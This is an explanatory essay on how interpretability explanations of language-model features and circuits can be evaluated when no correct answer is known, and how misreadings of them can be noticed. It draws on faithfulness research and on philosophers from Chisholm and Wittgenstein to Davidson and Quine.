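# Evaluating Explanations Without a Known Correct Answer, and Recognising Misunderstanding

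## What counts as an explanation, a correct answer and a misunderstanding

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce their answers through billions of arithmetic steps that no person designed individually. Interpretability research tries to explain what those steps accomplish. Its explanations range from a short label for one component to a diagram of many components working together. They are hard to check because there is usually no ground truth, meaning an independently known correct answer, to compare them with.

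In an invented example, a researcher finds that one internal feature of a language model becomes active on contracts, statutes and court rulings, and reports that the feature "detects legal text". A colleague reads this and decides to use the feature as an alarm for conversations in which the model gives legal advice. The label may be wrong, because the feature may respond to long formal sentences, which are common in law. Or the label may be right and the colleague may have misread it, since a chatty message about a parking fine is legal advice but looks nothing like a contract. There is no known correct answer against which to check either the label or the colleague's reading of it.

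### What there is to explain inside a model

A language model splits a text into short pieces and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each piece, often thousands of them, called an activation. Anyone who runs the model can record all these numbers, but it is hard to tell what they represent. A single number (the output of one "neuron") often helps represent several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many numbers. A pattern that seems to represent one thing is called a feature.

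One common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that researchers train on a large collection of activations. Its first half turns an activation into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Its second half rebuilds the original activation from the few entries that remain. Each entry in the long list is a candidate feature. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and a small number of active entries, and nothing in it says what an entry should mean. The meaning comes afterwards, when a person or another language model reads the passages on which the feature was most active and writes a phrase such as "detects legal text". (Some newer methods skip the separate features and produce a text description of the whole activation.)

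A feature label covers one component, so to explain a behaviour, researchers also look for a circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a part of the network's neurons and connections that contains at least one path from input to output. In the paper's account, a full explanation consists of the circuit (the "where") and a mapping from the numbers in it to the steps of a simpler algorithm (the "what"). For a network that recognises rectangles, the explanation might be that some parts find edges, others find right angles, and a last part checks that there are four right angles.

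Labelling a feature from examples shows only what it correlates with. To test whether a component has an effect, researchers intervene on it while the model runs. They can set a feature to zero, replace its value with the one it had on a different text, or add it to an activation where it was absent. If the model is continuing a contract and its prose turns casual when the feature is removed, the feature contributed to the formal style. Researchers can test inputs in the same way. The importance of a part $S$ of an input $x$ is the model's output with the part minus its output without it, $f(x) - f(x \setminus S)$.

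Interventions have two limits. Deleting part of a natural input means replacing it with something else, and the altered input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. More importantly, the experiment in the invented case would give the same result whether the feature represented legal text or formal prose with numbered clauses. It shows that the feature matters, but not which label is correct.

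### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Psychologists often treat an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and an answer can satisfy the person who asked without being true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) urges researchers to distinguish between two existing terms, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process by which the model reached its output. The explanation "detects legal text" is highly plausible because it is brief, names a familiar category and fits the passages that the researcher looked at, but it would be just as plausible if it were false.

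Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not rate faithfulness at all, because anyone who could see that an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also reject judging faithfulness against reference answers written by people, since these show what the model should do rather than what it does.

They also argue that an explanation can be useful without being correct, using a fictional system as an example. The system highlights random meaningful words in the input as the supposed reason for the model's answer when the model is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and ignore the silly ones, so they make better decisions even though none of the highlights accurately shows how the model worked.

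Much evaluation of explanations still measures plausibility, sometimes by design. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) presents a marking scheme modelled on those teachers use for essays, and a dataset of 26,000 explanations. Evaluators check such things as grammar, cohesion, conciseness and whether the evidence is plausible. The scheme leaves out fidelity (another word for faithfulness) as too specific to the internal workings of AI models. That is reasonable for a general-purpose rubric, but it means an explanation can earn full marks even if it describes a process that never took place.

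Plausibility also misleads because readers tend to check an explanation of a model against the world instead of against the model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two meanings of "ground truth". The first is the set of factors that produce the outcome, such as the symptoms that mark a disease. The second is the set of factors that move the model's prediction, whether or not the model learned the right relationship. An explanation of the model should be judged only against the second, so if the model relies on a spurious cue, a faithful explanation has to include it.

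A respectable reason for a decision is not always a faithful explanation of it. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) retells the case of a hiring system that Amazon examined in 2018, which counted membership of a chess club in an applicant's favour but membership of a women's chess club against her. If the system had explained a rejection with "The candidate lacks senior experience", the reason would have been respectable but possibly unfaithful. "The word *women's* lowered the score" would have been a faithful explanation, even though the reason is appalling. A model can therefore give a wrong answer together with a faithful account of how it got there, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, so an error in the answer is not evidence against the explanation.

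If people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, researchers need another way to test it. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests relied on three assumptions, usually unstated: that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, that a model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning about them is similar, and that separate parts of an input contribute independently to the result. Each assumption gives a way to detect an unfaithful explanation, but each is open to doubt. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, in which proxies rely on different assumptions and conclusions vary across tasks and models.

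Jacovi and Goldberg would also stop judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will fail to match the model's behaviour on some input. They would instead ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. For example, the explanation "detects legal text" might be faithful for English contracts but not for French ones.

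### Three situations called "no ground truth"

Writers on explanation say "there is no ground truth" in three quite different situations, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes the answer is private, meaning that only one person has it. The standard case is what a speaker meant by a remark. The listener cannot look it up, but the speaker can say "no, I meant the other one", and that correction is authoritative. In the invented example, what the researcher meant by "legal text" is a private answer, which the colleague could get by asking.

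Sometimes the answer is hidden, meaning that it exists but nobody can observe it. Madsen and colleagues put explanations of language models in this category because, they argue, the models are too complex for people to write down what a correct explanation would be. What a model represents but does not show in its output is also hidden. The researcher who labelled the feature has no more authority on that than the colleague does, and both must rely on indirect tests.

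Sometimes there is no single answer, because several incompatible descriptions fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues found this in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which they trained to compute XOR. This logical function gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate every possible circuit and run each one as if it were the whole network. They found 85 different circuits that reproduced the behaviour without error. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit.

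The team also tried the opposite approach. They wrote down two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where each might be running. To test each placement, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the matching change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 successful placements between them, so the test did not show which one the network used.

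These explanations conflict with one another. Two accounts can both be true if they describe different behaviours or different levels of detail, so Méloux and colleagues counted explanations as incompatible only if they had the same goal and the same way of simplifying but named different algorithms or different locations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the numbers, up to about four tasks. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

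These results come from toy networks, and nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large language model. The paper concedes that the problem might not occur in larger models, but argues that anyone who thinks it disappears with size should show why. A partial check supports this position. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

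The result also undermines the assumption that the same predictions imply the same reasoning. Méloux and colleagues found 56 ways to write XOR using only AND, OR and negation, nested at most three deep.

Even when many explanations are right, others can be wrong. A circuit that computes XOR incorrectly is still wrong, however many others compute it correctly. But an explanation can't be called wrong merely because it differs from another that passed. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic approach, which is to ask only whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it, and not whether it is the true one.

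In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a single correct answer is hidden or doesn't exist. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take the more hopeful view that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. They argue that how closely a given explanation fits the model is therefore well defined. They require explanations to be causal and falsifiable, and they acknowledge that success depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because a well-defined measure of fit can still give 85 circuits the top score. For the legal-text feature, it is sensible to treat the answer as hidden as long as a further test might distinguish between the rival labels.

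### Misunderstanding, and knowing the errors in advance

Whether a reader has understood an explanation is a separate question from whether the explanation is correct. The clearest definitions of non-understanding and misunderstanding come from research on conversation. Hirst, McRoy and colleagues (1994), in *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings*, say that a listener fails to understand when she finds no complete and unique interpretation of what she heard, either because she finds none or because she cannot choose between two. She is aware of this failure. She misunderstands when she settles on an interpretation that she believes is complete and correct but that the speaker did not intend, and at least at first she is unaware of the mistake.

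They distinguish non-understanding and misunderstanding from misconception, which is an error in what someone believed before the conversation began. If a researcher labels a feature "legal", meaning the style of contracts, a colleague who wonders whether the label covers tax forms has not understood it. A colleague who assumes it covers any talk of the law has misunderstood it. One who thinks that every feature is a single neuron has a misconception.

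Someone who knows they have not understood can ask, but someone who has misunderstood is unaware of it and has no reason to. McRoy and Hirst, in *The Repair of Speech Act Misunderstandings by Abductive Inference*, say that people normally presume they have understood as long as nothing unusual turns up. In conversation something unusual often does turn up, and speakers have well-practised ways of correcting the problem, known as repair. A colleague who misreads a written label on a feature gets no reply that could reveal the mistake.

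This definition compares what the listener understood with what the speaker meant, which only the speaker knows. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes the model, and the correct answer there is hidden, if there is one. If the researcher is wrong about the model, the colleague can understand exactly what the researcher meant and still come away with a false belief. There are therefore two questions: how to judge an explanation when nobody knows the correct one, and how a reader can notice having misread it.

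One way to catch a misreading is to know beforehand what misreadings look like. A theory of error describes in advance how an explanation or its reader can go wrong, and one of the most carefully worked-out examples concerns school subtraction. In the late 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton built BUGGY, a program to diagnose pupils' mistakes. The group later analysed several thousand pupils' tests with a successor program. Brown and VanLehn (1980) reported in *Repair Theory* that most systematic mistakes were small variations on the correct procedure, followed consistently. They called these variations bugs, as distinct from slips, in which a pupil does something unintended.

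The bug in their catalogue that sounds most common is never borrowing and taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so that 81 − 38 comes out as 57 instead of 43. Saying that a pupil has this bug predicts the exact digits of the pupil's wrong answers across a whole test. The whole test is needed because a single answer can fit more than one bug. A pupil with this bug gets 67 for 80 − 27, but so does a pupil with another bug in the catalogue, who borrows correctly except when the top digit is zero, and then copies down the bottom digit. The two pupils give different answers to 81 − 38, which the second pupil gets right.

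In a related chapter Brown and VanLehn called the catalogue an "extensional, ad hoc theory of bugs", meaning that it lists the errors without deriving them from anything. Repair Theory was their attempt at a derivation. It deletes a step from the correct procedure, follows the damaged procedure until it gets stuck, and works out how a pupil might improvise. With the borrowing step gone, a pupil facing 1 − 8 might swap the digits, write zero or give up, and the researchers had observed all three. The theory also produced a pupil who adds the two digits, which they had not yet seen. (Their "repair" is this improvisation, and has nothing to do with repair in conversation.)

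Even in subtraction the catalogue had gaps. Orey and Burton (a different Burton) reported in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (1992) that diagnostic programs of this type could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Feldman, Cho and colleagues objected more generally in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students’ Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (2018) that errors specified by hand do not cover misconceptions nobody has seen before. Their system instead infers from a pupil's answers how the pupil has wrongly combined basic skills, though this still requires knowing what those skills are.

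Those results come from a subject where the tutor knows that 81 − 38 is 43 and can write out the correct procedure that every bug departs from. The colleague reading the label "detects legal text" has no such procedure to start from, and nobody has compiled a list of the ways to misread a feature label.

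## Philosophical arguments on whether misunderstanding can be recognised without a criterion

A teacher who can subtract sees that 57 is the wrong answer to 81 − 38, even if she has never heard of the bug that produced it. Philosophers have long argued over whether people can also tell good beliefs from bad ones when they have no correct answer to start from, like the colleague with the feature label. Some of their arguments apply directly to how people notice a misunderstanding.

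### The problem of the criterion

In *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982), Roderick Chisholm introduces the problem with a pile of apples, an image he takes from Descartes. Sorting good apples from bad is easy because people already know how each kind looks, feels and tastes. To sort true beliefs from false ones, they need a good method. The obvious way to choose one is to check which method picks out true beliefs, but this requires already knowing which beliefs are true. Chisholm calls this circle "the wheel". The puzzle goes back to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus.

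Tests of explanations face the same circularity. Suppose a researcher tests the label "detects legal text" by removing the feature it describes from a model and checking whether the model's writing becomes less like legal text. She trusts the test because good explanations have passed it and bad ones have failed. To establish that record, somebody must have known which explanations were good without using the test.

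Chisholm separates the question of what we know from the question of how we decide whether we know it. A sceptic says that nobody can answer either question, because answering each requires first answering the other. A "methodist", in Chisholm's sense, starts with a criterion and uses it to identify knowledge. A "particularist" starts with things people plainly know and works out criteria from those.

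Chisholm's example of methodism is the empiricism of Locke and Hume, who accepted a belief only if it came from sense experience in the right way. He objects that Locke never explained how he arrived at such a sweeping criterion. He also objects that the criterion rules out too much, since by Hume's standard nobody can know that there are trees or houses. The second objection is particularist, because Chisholm is judging the criterion by cases he is already sure of.

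Chisholm sides with the particularists and admits that this begs the question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* argues that the problem goes beyond failing to persuade opponents, because particularists have no reasons at all for their starting beliefs. Any reason they gave would become a new starting point. Robert Amico made a similar complaint, and Chisholm replied that particularism at least lets philosophers give a reasonable account of knowledge. The sceptic is no better off, because the claim that neither question can be answered independently is also an assumption.

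Philosophers disagree about how many replies there are to the problem of the criterion. Andrew Cling counts eight that avoid scepticism, while Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, allows only two solutions, one of them sceptical. The reply closest to scientific practice is reflective equilibrium, in which people start with a mixture of beliefs and revise those that fit worst until the whole set makes the most sense. A researcher might give up a label because it failed a trusted test, and later give up the test because it rejected a label she had strong reasons to believe. The danger is that mistaken beliefs can also fit together well.

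Chisholm also quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, whose example suggests how people notice errors without settling these questions. A sensible traveller takes a wrong turning and walks on without suspicion while the road is good, and others follow him. When the road ends in a coal pit, he needs no great judgement to see that he has gone wrong, and he may even work out what misled him. He can do this without a theory of how travellers get lost, but he has to know that he was not heading for a coal pit, and he doesn't discover his mistake until he reaches it.

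### Starting from criteria

Interpretability researchers already have rival explanations and need some way to choose between them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from a case in which two research teams studied the same algorithmic task and explained the same model with contradictory mechanisms, though both explanations appeared valid. The paper proposes choosing between such explanations using a list of "explanatory virtues" drawn from the philosophy of science.

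To qualify as mechanistic, an explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a continuous chain from cause to effect, and make predictions that could fail. The virtues then rank the explanations that qualify. Accuracy is $P(x_T \mid E)$, the probability that explanation $E$ gives to $x_T$, the data researchers had when they devised it. Fruitfulness is $P(x_I \mid E)$, the probability it gives to $x_I$, data that came later. Precision measures how narrowly the explanation concentrates its predictions. "Responds to certain kinds of text" has very little precision, because hardly any observation could count against it.

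Scope, the ability to cover many observations with one idea, also has a formula. For data already observed, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it co-explanation:

$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_T \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_{T,i} \mid E)}$$

The top of the fraction is the probability of all the observations together, and the bottom is what that probability would be if they were independent. Suppose a researcher runs a contract and its French translation through the model, and her explanation is "the feature responds to legal content in any language". She isn't sure the contract has enough legal content to activate the feature, so she gives each text a probability of 1/2. But her explanation implies that either both texts will activate it or neither will. The probability that both do is therefore 1/2, twice the 1/4 it would be if they were independent, so the co-explanation is $\log_2 2$, or one bit.

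The list includes coherence only as consistency, meaning that an explanation must not contradict itself. Simplicity is harder to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider counting the things an explanation mentions, measuring the length of its description in bits, and finding the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. Sparse autoencoders ordinarily use a count, favouring descriptions with few active features. In earlier work, Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length instead, and report that this gave a principled way to choose the number of features and avoided unwanted splitting of one feature into several.

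The physicist David Deutsch supplied a further virtue, being hard to vary. If the supposed legal feature also fires on recipes, a defender can change the label to "legal text and recipes". The new label fits more of the data but is longer. With $k(E)$ for complexity, an explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

$$\log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E)$$

which means that no small edit improves the fit by more than it adds in complexity. A label that keeps gaining from new exceptions is not at such a maximum.

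Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the list to existing methods and find that sparse autoencoders do reasonably well on falsifiability, but some of their features affect the model's behaviour so little that they amount to free parameters. Circuits do well on causes but badly on scope, because researchers usually describe one circuit at a time. Compact proofs, a newer technique, do best. They convert an explanation into a mathematical proof that the model's accuracy on a task cannot fall below a certain figure. A very long brute-force computation can also produce a tight bound, so the test is whether the explanation yields a good bound from a short proof. Nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds this way for much larger models.

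The proposal's weak point is that these virtues may only make explanations attractive, rather than track truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth. This leaves open whether simplicity, for instance, qualifies, and they refer readers to a 2018 book by the philosopher Samuel Schindler for the argument. A direct check would take many pairs of rival explanations and count how often the simpler one was correct. But it would need explanations already known to be correct, which brings back the original circularity.

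People may also value these properties for reasons unrelated to truth. For their marking scheme for explanations, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues drew on a survey by Tim Miller, who found that people judge explanations by probability, simplicity, generality and coherence with what they already believe. A reader may therefore like "detects legal text" because it is simple, whether or not simplicity is evidence of truth. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues tested their own criteria by measuring how far evaluators agreed when applying them. Such agreement shows that people can apply a criterion consistently, but they could do the same with a criterion unrelated to truth.

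Even people who accept the same virtues can interpret them differently. Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), used the example of Copernicus, who put the sun rather than the earth at the centre of the planets' motions. His system was no simpler than Ptolemy's for calculating a planet's position, but it was simpler for explaining in outline why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. People could not settle the dispute by appealing to simplicity until they agreed on which of these tasks should be simple.

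On the face of it, a precise explanation is less likely to be true. "The feature fires on English contracts of more than two pages" can fail in more ways than "the feature fires on some contracts". Karl Popper made this point about scientific theories in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, and valued bold claims because they are easy to refute. Precision and falsifiability are useful in explanations for the same reason. They don't show that an explanation is true, but they help us find out sooner if it is false. This is a more modest role than Ayonrinde and Jaburi give them, and it doesn't require prior proof that explanations with these virtues tend to be true.

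### The pupil who adds two

People can give and follow explanations without a criterion that rules out every error. In section 87 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines someone explaining that by "Moses" he means the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt. A listener could ask what he means by "Egypt" or "the Israelites", then question the words of the reply, and still have questions about words as simple as "red" and "sweet". If every explanation needed another to support it, nobody would ever understand anything. Wittgenstein answers that an explanation serves to remove or prevent a misunderstanding that would arise without it, not every misunderstanding someone could imagine.

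He compares a rule to a signpost. A determined traveller could read a signpost as pointing backwards, but nothing is wrong with it if people normally get where they are going. Similarly, a person can imagine an abyss behind the front door without doubting that it is safe to open. The researcher could prevent the misreading her colleague was about to make by telling him that "legal text" means documents such as statutes and excludes chat about parking fines. She need not also rule out the reading "text that is lawful to publish".

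This relies on knowing which misunderstandings would arise in normal circumstances, and Wittgenstein treats that as a matter of experience. People have much more experience of reading signposts than of reading labels on a language model's internal features, so the researcher may not know what to warn her colleague about.

Wittgenstein's best-known example of a misunderstanding begins in section 185 of the *Philosophical Investigations*. A teacher trains a pupil to continue number series on the order "add 2", and checks his work up to 1000. The pupil makes no mistakes, but when he is asked to continue past 1000, he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher tells him to look at what he is doing, and he replies that he went on in the same way as before. Going back over the old examples does not help, because they fit his understanding of the order as well as the teacher's. He has taken "add 2" as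 other people would take an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and 6 up to 3000.

The teacher might protest that she had always meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein accepts this, but points out that she had not thought of that step in advance, let alone the infinitely many others. He takes her claim to mean something like "if someone had asked me what comes after 1000, I would have said 1002".

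The teacher recognises the mistake as soon as she sees 1004, even though it was not on any list of pupils' mistakes she had seen. She could not have recognised it earlier, because every answer up to 1000 was correct. A longer test would have caught this pupil, but not one who goes wrong at 5000.

The case appears to raise a worse problem, which Saul Kripke set out in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now gives 125 as the answer to 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, the answer should be 5. Past sums do not refute the suggestion, since they fit both functions. Past instructions do not help either, because the sceptic can reinterpret their words. The person's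 dispositions also fail to settle it, because people are disposed to make mistakes, and what someone would answer is not always what they should answer.

Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about a person makes it true that they meant addition. Kripke finds in Wittgenstein a "sceptical solution" that accepts this conclusion and looks instead at when people are entitled to say that someone means addition. A community says this of someone as long as his answers agree often enough with those its members are inclined to give. On this view, when a pupil told to keep adding 2 writes 1004 after 1000, the others are entitled to say that he has not grasped the rule.

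Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker rejected this reading in *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984). They pointed out that Wittgenstein, after stating in section 201 the paradox that any action can be made to fit a rule, calls it a misunderstanding. The paradox arises only if grasping a rule always means interpreting it, and Wittgenstein says people can also grasp a rule in a way that shows in what they call following it or going against it. For Baker and Hacker, writing 1002 after 1000 is part of what "add 2" means, so a community isn't needed to connect the rule to the answer. John McDowell, in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984), also denied that understanding is always interpretation, but gave more weight to shared customs. On his view, someone trained in a practice can hear what another person means without first forming a hypothesis.

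On each of these views the teacher can recognise the mistake without a list, but the views differ if the whole class writes 1004. Baker and Hacker can say that everyone has gone wrong, or that the class is following some other rule. Kripke denied that the right answer is by definition the one most people give, but on his account nobody inside such a community is entitled to object. It matters which view is right when agreement among readers is the only check on an explanation. The textual argument favours Baker and Hacker, since Wittgenstein goes on to reject the paradox, but that alone does not answer Kripke's sceptic.

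### Understanding what no theory covered

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker of a wholly unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts, and in what circumstances. But a person accepts a sentence because of both what it means and what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Someone who accepts "Es regnet" under a clear sky may be using the words to mean that the sun is shining, or may mean that it is raining and be mistaken.

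Davidson starts from the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things, and works out meanings on that basis. If German speakers generally accept "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby, the sentence probably means that it is raining. The interpreter can then identify particular mistakes, such as when a speaker accepts the sentence under a clear sky. Without a background of agreement, the interpreter could not tell what the speaker was wrong about.

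In his later essay *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, Davidson turned to speakers who share a language but use it wrongly. The title comes from Mrs Malaprop in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Audiences understand her even though nothing they learned as part of English gives "epitaph" the meaning "epithet", so Davidson asks what their understanding consists in.

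Davidson describes interpretation with two theories, using "theory" loosely for whatever would describe a person's ability to interpret what someone says. The hearer's *prior theory* is how he is prepared to interpret this speaker, given everything he knows about her. By that theory, Mrs Malaprop is praising some disordered tomb inscriptions. This is absurd in the circumstances, so the hearer suspects a slip or a joke. "Epithets" and "arrangement" sound like the words she used, which suggests what she meant. The hearer then adopts a *passing theory*, the one by which he actually interprets the remark, in which "epitaphs" means epithets.

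The speaker also has two theories. Her prior theory is what she believes the hearer's prior theory to be, and her passing theory is the one she intends him to use. Mrs Malaprop thinks "epitaphs" is the ordinary word, so she expects him to have no difficulty. Communication succeeds because the two passing theories match, although the prior theories did not. Next time the hearer may begin with a different prior theory for Mrs Malaprop, while keeping his old one for everyone else.

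The hearer also does not have to know who made the mistake. When Davidson first read a magazine article about a comedian's "malaprops", he thought the writer had misused the word and should have written "malapropisms". Dictionaries accept both words, so the mistake was Davidson's, but he had still understood the writer.

Davidson says that people arrive at a passing theory through "wit, luck, and wisdom", with only rough maxims and no strict rules to guide them. He concludes that there is no such thing as a language, if a language is a set of shared conventions learned beforehand and then applied. *Systematic Meaning and Linguistic Diversity* (1998) argues that he should have gone further, because slips and nicknames also count against the idea that meaning requires a systematic theory. Whichever view is right, hearers can cope with errors without being given a list of them beforehand.

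The hearer notices the mistake because the remark is absurd, but many mistakes are not absurd. If someone says that a parcel will come on Tuesday when she means Thursday, the sentence makes sense and the hearer waits in on the wrong day. In Davidson's examples the hearer does notice the mistake, so they cannot show how often hearers fail to. His account also assumes that the speaker considers what her audience is ready to understand. A colleague who finds a database label written for other readers has his prior theory but little to correct it with. How speakers deal with such trouble while they are still talking is an empirical question.

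### Where the idea of error comes from, and how charity can hide it

To notice a mistake, people need the idea that they could be mistaken. Davidson argued in *Rational Animals* (1982) that nobody can have beliefs without this idea. Someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket, and finds the pocket empty, is surprised. His state of mind changes, and he also recognises that his earlier belief was false.

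Davidson traced this idea to what he called triangulation. *The Second Person* (1992) describes a child learning to say "table". Considered alone, the child could be responding to the table, to the pattern of light reaching her eyes, or to any event in the causal chain between them. When a teacher sees the same table and watches the child respond, the table stands out as the relevant cause because it is where the causal chains leading to the two of them meet. Once they usually respond alike, their responses can also differ. If the child says "table" when the teacher sees a chair, one of them can be wrong about the object they are both looking at.

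Davidson thought such interaction was necessary for the idea of error, though not sufficient without language. But it may not be necessary, because a person alone could apparently learn about mistakes by finding a pocket unexpectedly empty. And when two people differ, they can tell that something is wrong but not which of them is mistaken. The weaker claim that a second observer of the same object can expose errors the first would miss does not depend on Davidson's whole theory. For the researcher and her colleague, the shared object would be the feature's behaviour on a new text, which each could predict before running the model.

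Charity can work in the opposite direction. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson himself describes a person who watches a ketch sail past and hears his companion admire the "yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but differ in the position of the smaller one. The companion may have mistaken one for the other. But if he has a clear view, Davidson says, it is more plausible that he uses "yawl" differently and has made no mistake about the boat. An interpreter who always chose the second explanation would never find anyone in error.

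Richard Grandy developed the objection in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The only man he can see with a martini glass is drinking water and is not a philosopher. In the garden, a philosopher whom Paul has never seen is drinking a martini. An interpreter who wants Paul's remark to be true will take it to be about the man in the garden. The better interpretation is that Paul is talking about the man in front of him and is wrong about both his drink and his profession. Grandy instead proposed a "principle of humanity", under which interpreters should assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected much as their own are, and attribute to him the mistakes they would have made in his place.

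The objection applies with some force to feature labels. Suppose the colleague sees the feature fire on a recipe with numbered steps. Reading charitably, he decides that by "legal" the researcher must have meant "set out in numbered clauses", which fits and may even be a better label. But she meant law and was wrong about the feature, so he has corrected her without either of them noticing. If he had asked her what she meant, they would have found both her mistaken label and his misreading of it. Grandy's principle would help him here, because her mistake is understandable if she had looked mostly at contracts.

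W. V. Quine argued that questioning a speaker cannot always settle what they mean. In *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing does not decide between them, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and at a stage of its life. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the word for "same", and could do so in a way that fits any of the three readings. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could both fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still disagree with each other, and that there would be no fact about which was correct.

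Philosophers dispute whether the evidence supports rival translations equally. Gareth Evans, in *Identity and Predication* (1975), pointed to how speakers combine words. If "gavagai" meant a rabbit part, the phrase for "white gavagai" should apply to a brown rabbit with a white foot. Speakers who use it only for white rabbits seem to be talking about whole animals. A defender of Quine can adjust the translation of "white", but this makes the translation manual more awkward. The defender then has to explain why awkwardness is not evidence against the manual. Davidson accepted some indeterminacy but thought it harmless, like recording the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

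If Quine is right that no fact decides between two particular readings, a listener who adopts one has not misunderstood a speaker who prefers the other. The colleague's reading of "legal text" can still be a misunderstanding, because it leads him to expect the feature to fire on a chat about a parking fine, while the researcher expects that it won't. Testing the feature on one such chat is enough to show which prediction is right.

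That is also how Reid's traveller, the teacher and Mrs Malaprop's audience discover that something is wrong. Each expects something definite in one case, and something else happens. None of them needs a general theory of error or a universal criterion. But the arguments do not show that the revealing case will come up. If the pupil leaves school before anyone asks him to count past 1000, the teacher will still believe that he understood how to add 2.

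## What disagreement and agreement prove when there is no answer key

If two people disagree about how a feature will behave, running the model on one well-chosen text shows who is wrong. Often nobody knows which text to choose, or has time to test every label. But a conflict between two explanations is evidence of error even when nobody can tell which one is wrong.

Suppose Ada and Ben each label the same 100 features, and on 30 of them they give labels that cannot both be true. At least one label is wrong for each of those 30 features, so together they have made at least 30 mistakes, an average of 15 each. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the shares of features that Ada and Ben get wrong, and $d$ is the share on which they conflict, then

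$$e_A + e_B \ge d \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{e_A + e_B}{2} \ge \frac{d}{2}$$

We can work this out without knowing any of the correct labels. We can't tell from this who made the mistakes, since Ada could have made all 30. There may also be more than 30, because both can be wrong about the same feature. For example, Ada might say "legal text" and Ben "recipes" when the feature actually responds to numbered lists.

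The bound holds only if the labels conflict. "Contracts" and "statutes" are compatible if each is meant to name one thing the feature responds to, but they conflict if each is meant to name everything the feature responds to. Anyone who counts differences in wording as conflicts will report mistakes where there are none.

Agreement doesn't guarantee that anyone is right. Ada and Ben may both be right about the other 70 features, or both wrong about all of them, so their combined number of mistakes lies anywhere between 30 and 200. Adding more explainers doesn't change this. If six out of ten say "legal text", three say "formal prose" and one says "numbered lists", at least four are wrong, and seven are wrong if "formal prose" is correct. Setting an upper limit on the number of mistakes requires an assumption about how they arise.

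### Estimating the error rates of two imperfect tests

Medicine has the same difficulty. Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined "gold standard", meaning a method that is always right. They warn against treating one method, such as a senior doctor's diagnosis, as error-free, because anyone who correctly disagrees with the senior doctor is then marked wrong.

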